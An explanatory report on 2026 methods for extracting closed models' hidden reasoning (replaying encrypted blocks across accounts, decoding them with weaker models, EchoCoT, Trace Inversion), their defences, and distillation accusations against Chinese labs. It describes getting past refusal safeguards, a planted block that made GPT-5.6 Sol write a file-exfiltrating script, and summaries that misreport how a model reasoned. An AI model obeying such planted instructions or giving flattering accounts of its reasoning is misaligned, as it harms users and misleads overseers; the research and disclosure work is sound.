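A student model usually learns more from another model's reasoning than from its answers alone, which is one reason most providers of closed models withhold the reasoning. In 2026, several research groups used only the access a paying customer has to obtain what appears to be this hidden text, or to make substitutes that could also train a student. The most direct method exploited a flaw in how providers send encrypted reasoning to customers. Providers had fixed that flaw by August, but the other methods don't depend on it.

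### What the encryption guarantees

To continue a long task, a model needs its earlier reasoning. If the provider doesn't store this reasoning, the customer's software has to send it back with each request as an encrypted reasoning block, which the provider decrypts for the model. In Anthropic's API, each block carries a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the signature also lets the API check that Claude generated the block. The unreadable strings in Claude Code's session files are presumably these signatures.

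The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which makes the text unreadable without the key and adds a check value that stops matching if anyone changes the block. A customer therefore can't read the reasoning or add their own text to it.

However, a valid check value proves only that the provider made the block at some point. It doesn't prove who received the block, which conversation it came from or whether somebody has already used it. The provider can include these details in the calculation as associated data. If the associated data contains an account number, for example, the check fails when the block arrives from a different account. Encryption also leaves the block's length visible, as it does with network traffic.

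Providers had practical reasons not to restrict each block to one model, message history or platform. Customers switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task, delete old messages from long conversations and move between cloud platforms. For several hours in January 2026, blocks from one platform failed on another, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between the company's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex.

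### Old blocks in new conversations

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green described a weekend of experiments with these blocks. Changing any part of the encrypted data produced an error. But OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted an unaltered old block out of order, in a different session, and under a different account. OpenAI's blocks also worked across models. Green concluded that each company was probably using one global key for all its customers' reasoning.

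To test whether a model uses a block that the server accepts, Matthew Green had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number, then moved the resulting block to a new session under another account. The number appeared there without prompting. But when the original instructions told GPT-5.5 not to reveal the data, it mostly complied even after the move. A model could evidently read a block from another account, but Green had no reliable way to make it repeat the contents.

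The length of a block can also leak information. Matthew Green put a secret byte in an application's instructions and got the model to reason for longer when a given bit was 1 than when it was 0. He could then infer the bit from either the size of the block or the time the model took to reply. Tying blocks to accounts would not stop this.

OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the findings. Anthropic saw no security implications, though it said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Matthew Green still recommended that both companies stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before someone found a use for them.

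### Decoding the blocks

In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, by Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, reported a way to read the reasoning blocks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The blocks were not tied to a user or session, or in most cases to the model that had produced them. In July 2026, every Gemini model tested could read the reasoning of all the others, and the GPT-5.6 models could read that of all the earlier OpenAI models tested. Claude models could also read one another's reasoning, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's blocks.

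This mattered because providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, while cheaper models often have weaker safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues gave a strong model's reasoning block to a cheaper model from the same provider. The cheaper model treated the contents as its own earlier reasoning, and the researchers got it to write them out. The strong model never received a suspicious request, so a provider that monitored only that model would have seen nothing unusual.

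They checked the results by having each model solve 120 programming problems and comparing the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens billed. Snyk, a security company that contributed to the project, reports a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of their original length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summary that customers normally see.

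Panfilov and colleagues had no originals to compare with, so a text of the right length could still contain the wrong words. A cheaper model probably could not have matched the length so often without reading the block, but it might have paraphrased some passages.

They estimated that decoding 10,000 traces would cost about $720 at Claude Haiku 4.5's prices, assuming 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per trace. At that rate, decoding 1,000 traces, the number of Gemini traces used to train s1, would cost about $72. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the reasoning, but an attacker could avoid that cost by collecting reasoning blocks from other people's published logs.

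The decoded text also raised doubts about the official summaries. On one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described a methodical solution using the law of cosines, but in the decoded reasoning the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer before doing any work. Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, though they didn't measure how common these were, and each case depends on the decoding being accurate. If it is, customers who rely on the summaries may think a model reasoned more methodically than it did.

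### What people had published without knowing it

Because blocks worked across accounts, anyone who held a block could have had it decoded, including router operators and anyone who downloaded a public log. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 agent sessions from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and decoded the 315,320 blocks they contained. A language model then flagged private data in 1,028 blocks. That is 0.3% of the blocks, but the average session had 47 blocks, and 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one sensitive item.

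The scan yielded 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials. Much of the personal data belonged to people whom researchers had invented to test AI agents. But the items from real users' sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private encryption keys and 30 personal email addresses.

These sessions are also better evidence of accurate decoding than the matching lengths. Of the 704 sensitive items recovered from real users' reasoning, 640 also appeared in the visible chat. The decoding model was given only the block, so it could not have copied these items from the chat, and it is very unlikely to have guessed something like an API key.

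The other 64 items appeared nowhere in the visible chat. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the model had drawn them from its stored memory of the user, or that users had deleted them from the readable text before publishing. The decoding model may also have made some of them up.

Leaks often happened when a user asked the agent to clean up a session before sharing it. Suppose the developer with the failing login test asks the agent to remove every password from the log. The model has to find the passwords first, so it lists them in its hidden reasoning. The developer then publishes a log that looks clean but still contains all the passwords in an encrypted block.

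Nobody can redact text they can't read, so the only safe option is to delete the blocks before publishing a log. In its summary, Snyk advises people who have already shared a log to treat anything sensitive in the reasoning as exposed, which for a password means changing it.

An attacker could also hide instructions in a block. Panfilov and colleagues created a block containing an instruction to upload presentation files to an outside server, then added it to an unrelated session. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to add a slide to a presentation, it wrote one that also uploaded the file. A user who resumed a session shared by someone else could have received such a script without seeing the instruction in the chat.

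They reported all this to the providers before publishing. By August 2026, the attacks no longer worked.

### Getting a model to copy its own reasoning

*EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a customer can get models to copy their reasoning into text the customer can read, without an old block or a second model. The attack takes place while the model is using tools. Many APIs drop a model's reasoning once it has finished its reply but keep it during tool use, so that a coding agent, for example, still has its reason for running a test when the result comes back. The customer's software runs the tools and returns their results, so the customer can influence the model while it still has access to its reasoning.

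The method was tested on three open models, where each copy could be compared with the original. A copy counted as near-verbatim if its length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of the original's tokens matched exactly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced such a copy for 66.4% of 360 questions, GLM-5.2 for 41.9% and Qwen3.5-Plus for 30.8%. The copy of one 21,106-token trace from the DeepSeek model differed from the original in three of 1,132 lines, and only in mathematical notation.

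The evidence for closed models is weaker. Qu and colleagues tested three Gemini and two Claude models on 400 questions each. The share of copies within 10% of the reported length ranged from 9.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 36.5% for Gemini 2.5. Most of the Claude copies were off by 10% to 30%. This may be partly because the researchers didn't have the models' own tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, and counted with a public one.

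They also checked the copies against the providers' summaries. Copies within 30% of the right length supported an average of 85% to 99% of the summary's claims, depending on the model. But a plausible explanation written from scratch would probably support most of the summary too.

Even a perfect copy might differ slightly from the reasoning an ordinary user would have triggered, because the model also receives the request to use a tool. In the tests on open models, the final answers matched those given without this request 84–93% of the time, so the effect on the reasoning was probably modest.

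### Reconstructing reasoning from answers

Training a student model may not require the original reasoning text. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) presented Trace Inversion, a method that writes new reasoning to fit a known answer. They trained a model to reproduce an open model's visible reasoning from the question, the answer and a summary. They then used it to write reasoning for 10,000 answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and trained a student model on that reasoning. The queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173.

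The table gives the results for a Qwen student with 7 billion weights. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. R1-Weak is a student of DeepSeek's R1 with 1.5 billion weights.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
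| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, reconstructed with help from R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| R1-Weak's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, reconstructed with help from R1-Weak | 73.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline result is that the student scored 76.0% on MATH500 after training with reconstructed reasoning, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. But training on answers alone had made the student slightly worse, so the gain over the untrained student is 4.8 points. Training on R1's traces, which anyone can generate, worked equally well on JEEBench and better on a programming test. Since R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these subjects, a copier could have used R1 instead of the closed model and lost little.

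The results with R1-Weak are more worrying for providers. R1-Weak's own traces made the student worse, but combining its style of reasoning with GPT-5.4 mini's answers produced a student that beat the untrained one on both tests. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the closed model is much better than any open model the copier can use. The student's MATH500 score also rose with more data, from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000.

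The table also shows that the summaries alone are very poor training material, so withholding the full reasoning stops the simplest form of copying. Reconstruction gets around both this barrier and defences that alter traces to spoil training, because it never uses the original traces.

### Eliciting reasoning by example

Lu and colleagues used another method, Reasoning Exposure Prompting (REP). They showed a model several worked examples whose visible answers included the reasoning, and the model tended to follow the pattern. They tested only open models because the major providers' terms restrict this use of closed ones.

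Students trained on the resulting text scored 2.09 times as high as students trained on answers alone, averaged across several tests. This ratio overstates the improvement, because training on answers alone cut the student's MATH500 score from 71.0% to about 25%. In the best case for the smaller of the two teachers, the student trained on the resulting text averaged about 31.5% over five tests, roughly a fifth higher than the untrained student's 26.0%. The student trained on answers alone averaged 15.2%.

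REP's success also varied by model. Gemma 4 31B exposed the most reasoning, judging by how closely the visible text resembled its ordinary trace, while REP almost entirely failed on two of the Qwen models.

### Reasoning in the open

Luo, Ren and colleagues studied reasoning from the newest closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *Capable yet Parsimonious* (September 2026). They switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the lowest level for Astra, which doesn't let customers turn it off. They then used the API's standard custom-tool feature to give each model another place to write its intermediate steps.

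The models did almost as well this way as with their hidden reasoning:

| Model | Maths score, reasoning off | Hidden reasoning | Extracted reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not available | 97.5% | 93.8% |

The test had 80 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. But the jump from 25.0% to 91.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the extracted text helped the model find the answer, whereas Trace Inversion starts from an existing answer. Astra may still have done some of the work in its remaining hidden reasoning.

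The extracted text is new reasoning, not a copy of a hidden trace. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Luo and colleagues measured how much vocabulary it shared with the model's ordinary reasoning on the same question. The overlap score was 0.54, compared with 0.61 between two ordinary traces of the same problem. For closed models, they say they can't tell whether the extracted text reflects the model's internal reasoning.

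A stronger model's reasoning wasn't always more useful to other models. Astra wrote the shortest traces and often skipped elementary steps. When Luo and colleagues had other models read the traces, strong models recovered nearly all of Astra's accuracy, but weaker ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, recovered less. Some got the answer wrong even though the trace stated it. The researchers didn't train any student models on these traces, but the result fits the earlier finding that students learn less from a teacher that reasons too briefly.

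### A true copy or a useful substitute

These methods recover different things, though it is easy to call them all "stealing reasoning". Qu and colleagues tested reconstruction and REP by the same near-verbatim standard as EchoCoT. Their version of reconstruction never met it. REP met it on at most 1.9% of the 360 questions in the main test and at most 5% of the questions in any of three other sets.

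| Method | Evidence of a true copy | Evidence that it helps a student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoded blocks | Matching lengths on closed models, and private data that also appears in the chat | Not tested |
| EchoCoT | 30.8–66.4% near-verbatim on open models in the main test | Not tested |
| REP | 0.3–1.9% near-verbatim on open models in the same test | Modest gains over an untrained student |
| Trace Inversion | None for closed models | Gains on maths and science, none on code |
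| Extracted reasoning in Luo and colleagues | Similar wording and structure on open models | Tested only as text for other models to read |

Nobody trained a student model on the output of the methods with the best evidence of copying. Other work shows that genuine traces make good training data, so decoded traces would probably have worked too, but this is an inference.

It is also unclear how much less a copier gains from reconstructed traces than from real ones. Zhang and colleagues used R1 as a target, which let them compare its real traces with ones reconstructed using R1-Weak. The reconstructions scored 53 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. On JEEBench, training on real traces raised the Qwen student's score by 15.4 points, while training on reconstructed ones raised it by 8.0, about half as much. But when the reconstructing model had learned from R1 itself, training on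 its traces sometimes improved the student more than training on the real ones, perhaps because it left out R1's dead ends.

The difference between a reconstruction and a true copy is much larger for a user's privacy. A reconstruction might give a sensible account of how an agent fixed the login code, but it can't recover a password that appeared only in the hidden trace, which a true copy would contain. A true copy also matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model recognised a test question or considered deceiving its user, since a plausible reconstruction may leave that out.

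### Tying a block to its place

The worst consequence of the flaw in the blocks was that strangers could decode published logs. A fairly simple fix is for the provider to include the account in each block's associated data, so that it can reject any block that arrives from another account. This needs no extra storage, but it doesn't stop customers from decoding blocks from their own sessions, which is what a distiller would want to do.

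Panfilov and colleagues therefore propose also tying each block to its conversation and to the block before it. In simplified form, the next block would carry the value

tag(n+1) = H(user, session, H(block n, salt₂), salt₁)

where H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint, and the salts are extra values mixed into the calculation. If someone moves a single block to another conversation, the fingerprints no longer match. An attacker could still replay an entire conversation in order, but would need the whole session instead of one block.

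But customers have good reasons to change a conversation, such as trying two solutions from the same starting point or deleting old messages to save money. The proposal would let a conversation branch and would keep a combined fingerprint of its blocks, so that the provider could still check the remaining blocks after a customer deleted some. Panfilov and colleagues also suggest never accepting the same block twice. Taken literally, that would break ordinary use, because software that keeps its own history sends the old blocks back with every request.

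Other repairs avoid some of these problems but have costs of their own:

| Repair | What it prevents | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letting only the original model read a block | Decoding by a weaker model | Customers lose the reasoning when they switch models |
| Keeping reasoning on the provider's servers | Any attack that needs a copy of the block | Storage, and conflict with zero-retention contracts |
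| Retiring old encryption keys | Decoding of blocks already in public logs | Customers can't resume old sessions with their reasoning |
| Revoking suspicious blocks | Further use of a block after the provider detects misuse | The provider has to notice the misuse first |

Retiring old keys matters most for people who have already published logs, because rules for new blocks don't protect the old ones. To reduce disruption, Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers can exchange old blocks for new ones if they prove the session was theirs.

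According to Snyk's summary, providers largely fixed the flaw by checking that a block belongs to its conversation and model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes such a system. On the models it covers, a block works only if the system prompt, tools and all earlier messages are unchanged. A model can read blocks from only some other models, and some models' blocks work only in the account that produced them. Anthropic tells customers who have edited an earlier message that they can drop the blocks after it and continue, but Claude will lose the reasoning in those blocks.

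### The model still has to read it

None of these checks would stop EchoCoT, because the customer, conversation and model are all correct. The provider has to decrypt the reasoning before the model can use it, however strong the encryption, and the model might then repeat it.

Qu and colleagues tried several defences on the three open models, using 100 questions. The figures are the average share of near-verbatim copies.

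| Defence | Original attack | After the attacker adapted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.0% | – |
| Telling the model not to reveal its reasoning | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Hiding the number of reasoning tokens | 14.7% | 30.3% |
| Hiding all token counts | – | 12.0–15.0% |
| Deleting the reasoning after the first tool call | 0% | – |

An attacker can use token counts to work out how long a complete copy of the hidden reasoning should be. Hiding only the reasoning count doesn't help much, since an attacker can estimate it by subtracting the visible text's tokens from the total. Hiding every count works better, but then customers who pay by the token couldn't check their bills.

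Instructing the model not to reveal its reasoning was the most effective practical defence. It reduced near-verbatim copying to zero on Qwen3.5-Plus and GLM-5.2 even after the attacker adapted, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still copied its reasoning for 29% of questions. Providers can also train models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and closed models may already have had more of this training than the three tested.

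Deleting the reasoning stopped the attack completely, but it would make agents worse at their tasks. An agent that has just run the login test would get the result without its notes on what it suspected or why it chose that test.

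## Who is accused of distilling frontier models, and on what evidence?

Researchers tested these extraction methods on hundreds or thousands of questions. American AI companies say Chinese competitors have used similar methods on a far larger scale. By September 2026, the companies and the US government had accused eight Chinese developers by name. Most of the evidence comes from the accusers' own records, which outsiders can't inspect.

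### How the accusations spread

OpenAI began to complain of distillation in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. On February 12, 2026, it sent a more detailed memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, the memo accused DeepSeek employees of writing programs to collect American models' answers as training material, and of using disguised third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complained about other Chinese developers and university labs. Google published its own threat report on distillation in early 2026.

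On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 23 memo in which Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models.

In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign than any of these. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* puts the total at 28.8 million exchanges. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the American think tank SCSP, the activity ran from April 22 to June 5, so it began the day before the White House memo. According to a summary by the security company Aviatrix, the White House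 accused Moonshot in July of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest official accusation on September 8, 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (called Zhipu in China). They said that distillation was the core of these companies' model development and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

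Two days later, Anthropic published a report that attributed campaigns to seven labs. It left out StepFun but added the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime. On September 30, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the campaign to Moonshot.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published by far the most detail. In its February disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it says the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them.

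| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | Main basis for naming it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replies that avoid censored topics | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | Metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure and timing |

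DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but some of its requests were unusually well suited to training. DeepSeek gave Claude answers and asked for the reasoning that might have produced them. Trace Inversion uses a specially trained model for a similar purpose. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, for use in reinforcement learning. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

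Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report, gives much larger numbers. They cover different periods, so the daily averages in the last column are easier to compare.

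| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. They then turned the results into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Another lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

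The June letter seems to have done little to slow Alibaba down, judging by its two totals. If the letter counted all the earlier traffic, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges date from the period it covered. The other 122 million or so took place in the eight weeks after June 5, at about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

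These totals are not counts of training examples. Anthropic doesn't define an exchange, and if it means one request and one response, a coding agent can generate dozens while fixing a single bug. Some of the traffic also had other purposes. Alibaba used Claude to help build its own training software, and Zhipu used it mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

### Customers who received Claude without knowing it

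Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as if their own models had written them. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek picked out people using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Both companies saved at least some of the results for training.

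Customers supply the distiller with realistic tasks for free, which is an advantage over writing its own questions, but they lose their privacy. In two cases, material that users sent to a Chinese company ended up with an American one. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely to have links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek user who handled data for an agency of Russia's defence ministry exposed working credentials for a government database.

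Xiaomi answered customers with its own MiMo model, saved the conversations and later replayed them through Claude to make better training data. Most of the replaying began as a free trial of MiMo was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect conversations, but a company might also offer one simply to attract customers.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by moving encrypted blocks into new sessions. In August, Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw that makes this possible. Their experiments independently show that the method worked in July, when DeepSeek was allegedly using it, but not whether either company used it.

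OpenAI's case against Moonshot is similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators used manipulated interactions to get the models to reveal their protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database of stored conversations. OpenAI attributed parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the connection.

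### Resellers and second-hand conversations

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese lab that wants bulk access usually goes through an intermediary known as a transfer station. Transfer stations belong to the same market as the shadow APIs and relays that researchers have tested to see whether they swap in a different model. Many use stolen API keys, or accounts opened with false identities or stolen payment cards, and spread their customers' requests across them.

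Anthropic reports that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Banning a single account makes little difference to a network of that size. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also describe a cheaper method, in which companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers.

Many people use transfer stations just to write code or ask questions, so SCSP cautions that the presence of a transfer station doesn't prove that every customer is distilling. Transfer stations also make traffic harder to attribute. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

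Anthropic says that some intermediaries that sell access to models also save their customers' conversations without the customers' knowledge and sell them to AI labs. It names one buyer, SenseTime, and says the company's training data included Claude conversations bought from outside vendors. The vendors had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' sessions.

Anthropic probably knows this because SenseTime used Claude to write the software that processed the data and to launch and monitor its training runs. A more careful buyer would be very hard to catch, since it would never contact the provider and the original requests, written by ordinary customers, would look normal. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, therefore treats these purchases as harder to stop than direct campaigns.

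Anthropic makes the more serious claim that MiniMax set up its own transfer station through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none from China, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax created it to harvest conversations. That is weak evidence by itself, since a reseller might specialise in models its customers can't buy elsewhere. The hidden ownership would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't named the shell company or explained how it connected the company to MiniMax.

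### What the records can establish

A provider can see a great deal about its customers, but each kind of record supports a different part of the accusation.

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared payment methods and synchronised requests | One operator controls many accounts | Whether the operator is a lab or a reseller |
| Metadata that matches known employees | A company's staff used the model | Whether they were distilling, testing or writing software |
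| Thousands of similar prompts that ask for reasoning | Someone was probably producing training data | Which model, if any, trained on it |
| A rapid move to a newly released model | The user wanted its latest abilities | Ordinary developers upgrade quickly too |
| Training code and instructions in the requests | The company planned to train on the outputs, or did | How much the training achieved |

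Unauthorised access is the easiest allegation to prove. If Anthropic has correctly identified these companies, they broke its regional rules whatever they used Claude for. To show distillation, Anthropic also needs evidence of how they used Claude's answers. The SenseTime case is comparatively strong on this point because the company allegedly ran its training through Claude, while a burst of traffic before a product launch is much weaker evidence.

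Outsiders can verify almost none of this. In February, Anthropic published one prompt, which it said approximated those it had seen, but no account records, network addresses or payment data. In September, it published domain names and a network address for a group of deceptive dating apps, but nothing comparable for any of the distillation campaigns. It may not want to reveal how it detects distillers. It says it has given technical details to other AI companies and the authorities.

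Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports US restrictions on chip exports to China. In the February post, it argued that the Chinese labs' progress doesn't show that the restrictions have failed, because it depends partly on American models. These interests don't make Anthropic's records wrong, but they are a reason for someone else to check them.

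The US agencies' advisory lists which models each company supposedly used but doesn't explain how the agencies know, so it isn't clearly independent corroboration. The agencies may have their own intelligence, or they may be repeating what the American companies told them. OpenAI's separate findings about DeepSeek and Moonshot are more useful as corroboration because OpenAI can see traffic that Anthropic can't. Anthropic also says that unnamed industry partners saw some of the same actors on their platforms.

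The best evidence from outside the American companies comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

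Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had trained smaller Qwen models on material in languages other than Chinese that they generated with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Their paper doesn't support the larger claims about fake accounts or stolen reasoning, and they presumably wouldn't have published it if they had thought they were doing something shameful.

The same documents offer only limited support for the agencies' suspicion about the Chinese government. They encourage companies to use distillation to make AI cheaper, particularly in manufacturing, but don't tell them to distil American models. Officials could easily have known about the practice, since Chinese researchers were describing it in public, but that doesn't show they knew about fraudulent accounts.

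### Problems with the agencies' list

The advisory is much more specific than Anthropic about which models DeepSeek copied. NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But most of those models didn't exist yet when DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025.

| Model on the list | Release | Next R1 or V3 release |
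| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Updated R1, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
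| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't OpenAI model names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025.

The list makes more sense if "R1 and V3" includes later versions, since DeepSeek could have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2, for example. But then the dates are wrong, because Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, well after mid-2025. The agencies also describe R1 as a model released in early 2025, which suggests they mean the original version.

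They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data, but that figure is for the original V3, which could have learned from only a few of the listed models. DeepSeek had also said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so people who quoted it as the full cost of building the model were wrong whether or not DeepSeek used distillation.

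MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say it used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, a later version could have used it.

The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI licenses for anyone to download and build on commercially. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an account, so using it is not evidence of wrongdoing. The list also counts Google's image model twice, once as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and once under its nickname, Nano Banana. It looks like an inventory of every American model that someone connected with Moonshot had used, with little effort to separate improper use from legitimate use.

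The claim about Kimi K3 is more important and harder to judge. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Anthropic reported two days later that the requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes is by Zhipu, which sought the model's hacking skills and gave up because of Fable's safeguards. The one case could still be Moonshot's, if Anthropic didn't count Zhipu's failed attempt, but Anthropic hasn't publicly confirmed the agencies' account.

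These mistakes make the advisory poor evidence for which model learned from which, but they don't undermine the general accusation, which also rests on the companies' disclosures and the Chinese papers.

### Replies from China

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. TechInformed reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's claims. Alibaba didn't answer the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June or Reuters in November, and Moonshot didn't reply when CyberScoop asked about Kimi K3 in July. Their silence leaves Anthropic's specific claims about relayed customers unanswered, but it isn't an admission, especially from a company that might face sanctions or lawsuits.

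*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the US advisory groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also said China would take countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

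Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, said the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress and compared them to kicking away the ladder. Less than three months later, SenseTime was also accused.

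The strongest point in these replies is that distillation is legitimate in general, which the American companies don't dispute. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method", and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation. Neither the ministry nor Tian explains why a company would need thousands of accounts in false names.

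### How much of this is ordinary practice?

Much of what the accused companies allegedly did with Claude would be unremarkable elsewhere. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is fairly benign and uses a model to process and refine existing data. Developers also commonly use one model to grade another's answers. The agencies mention that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal programming, which is the purpose Anthropic sells it for.

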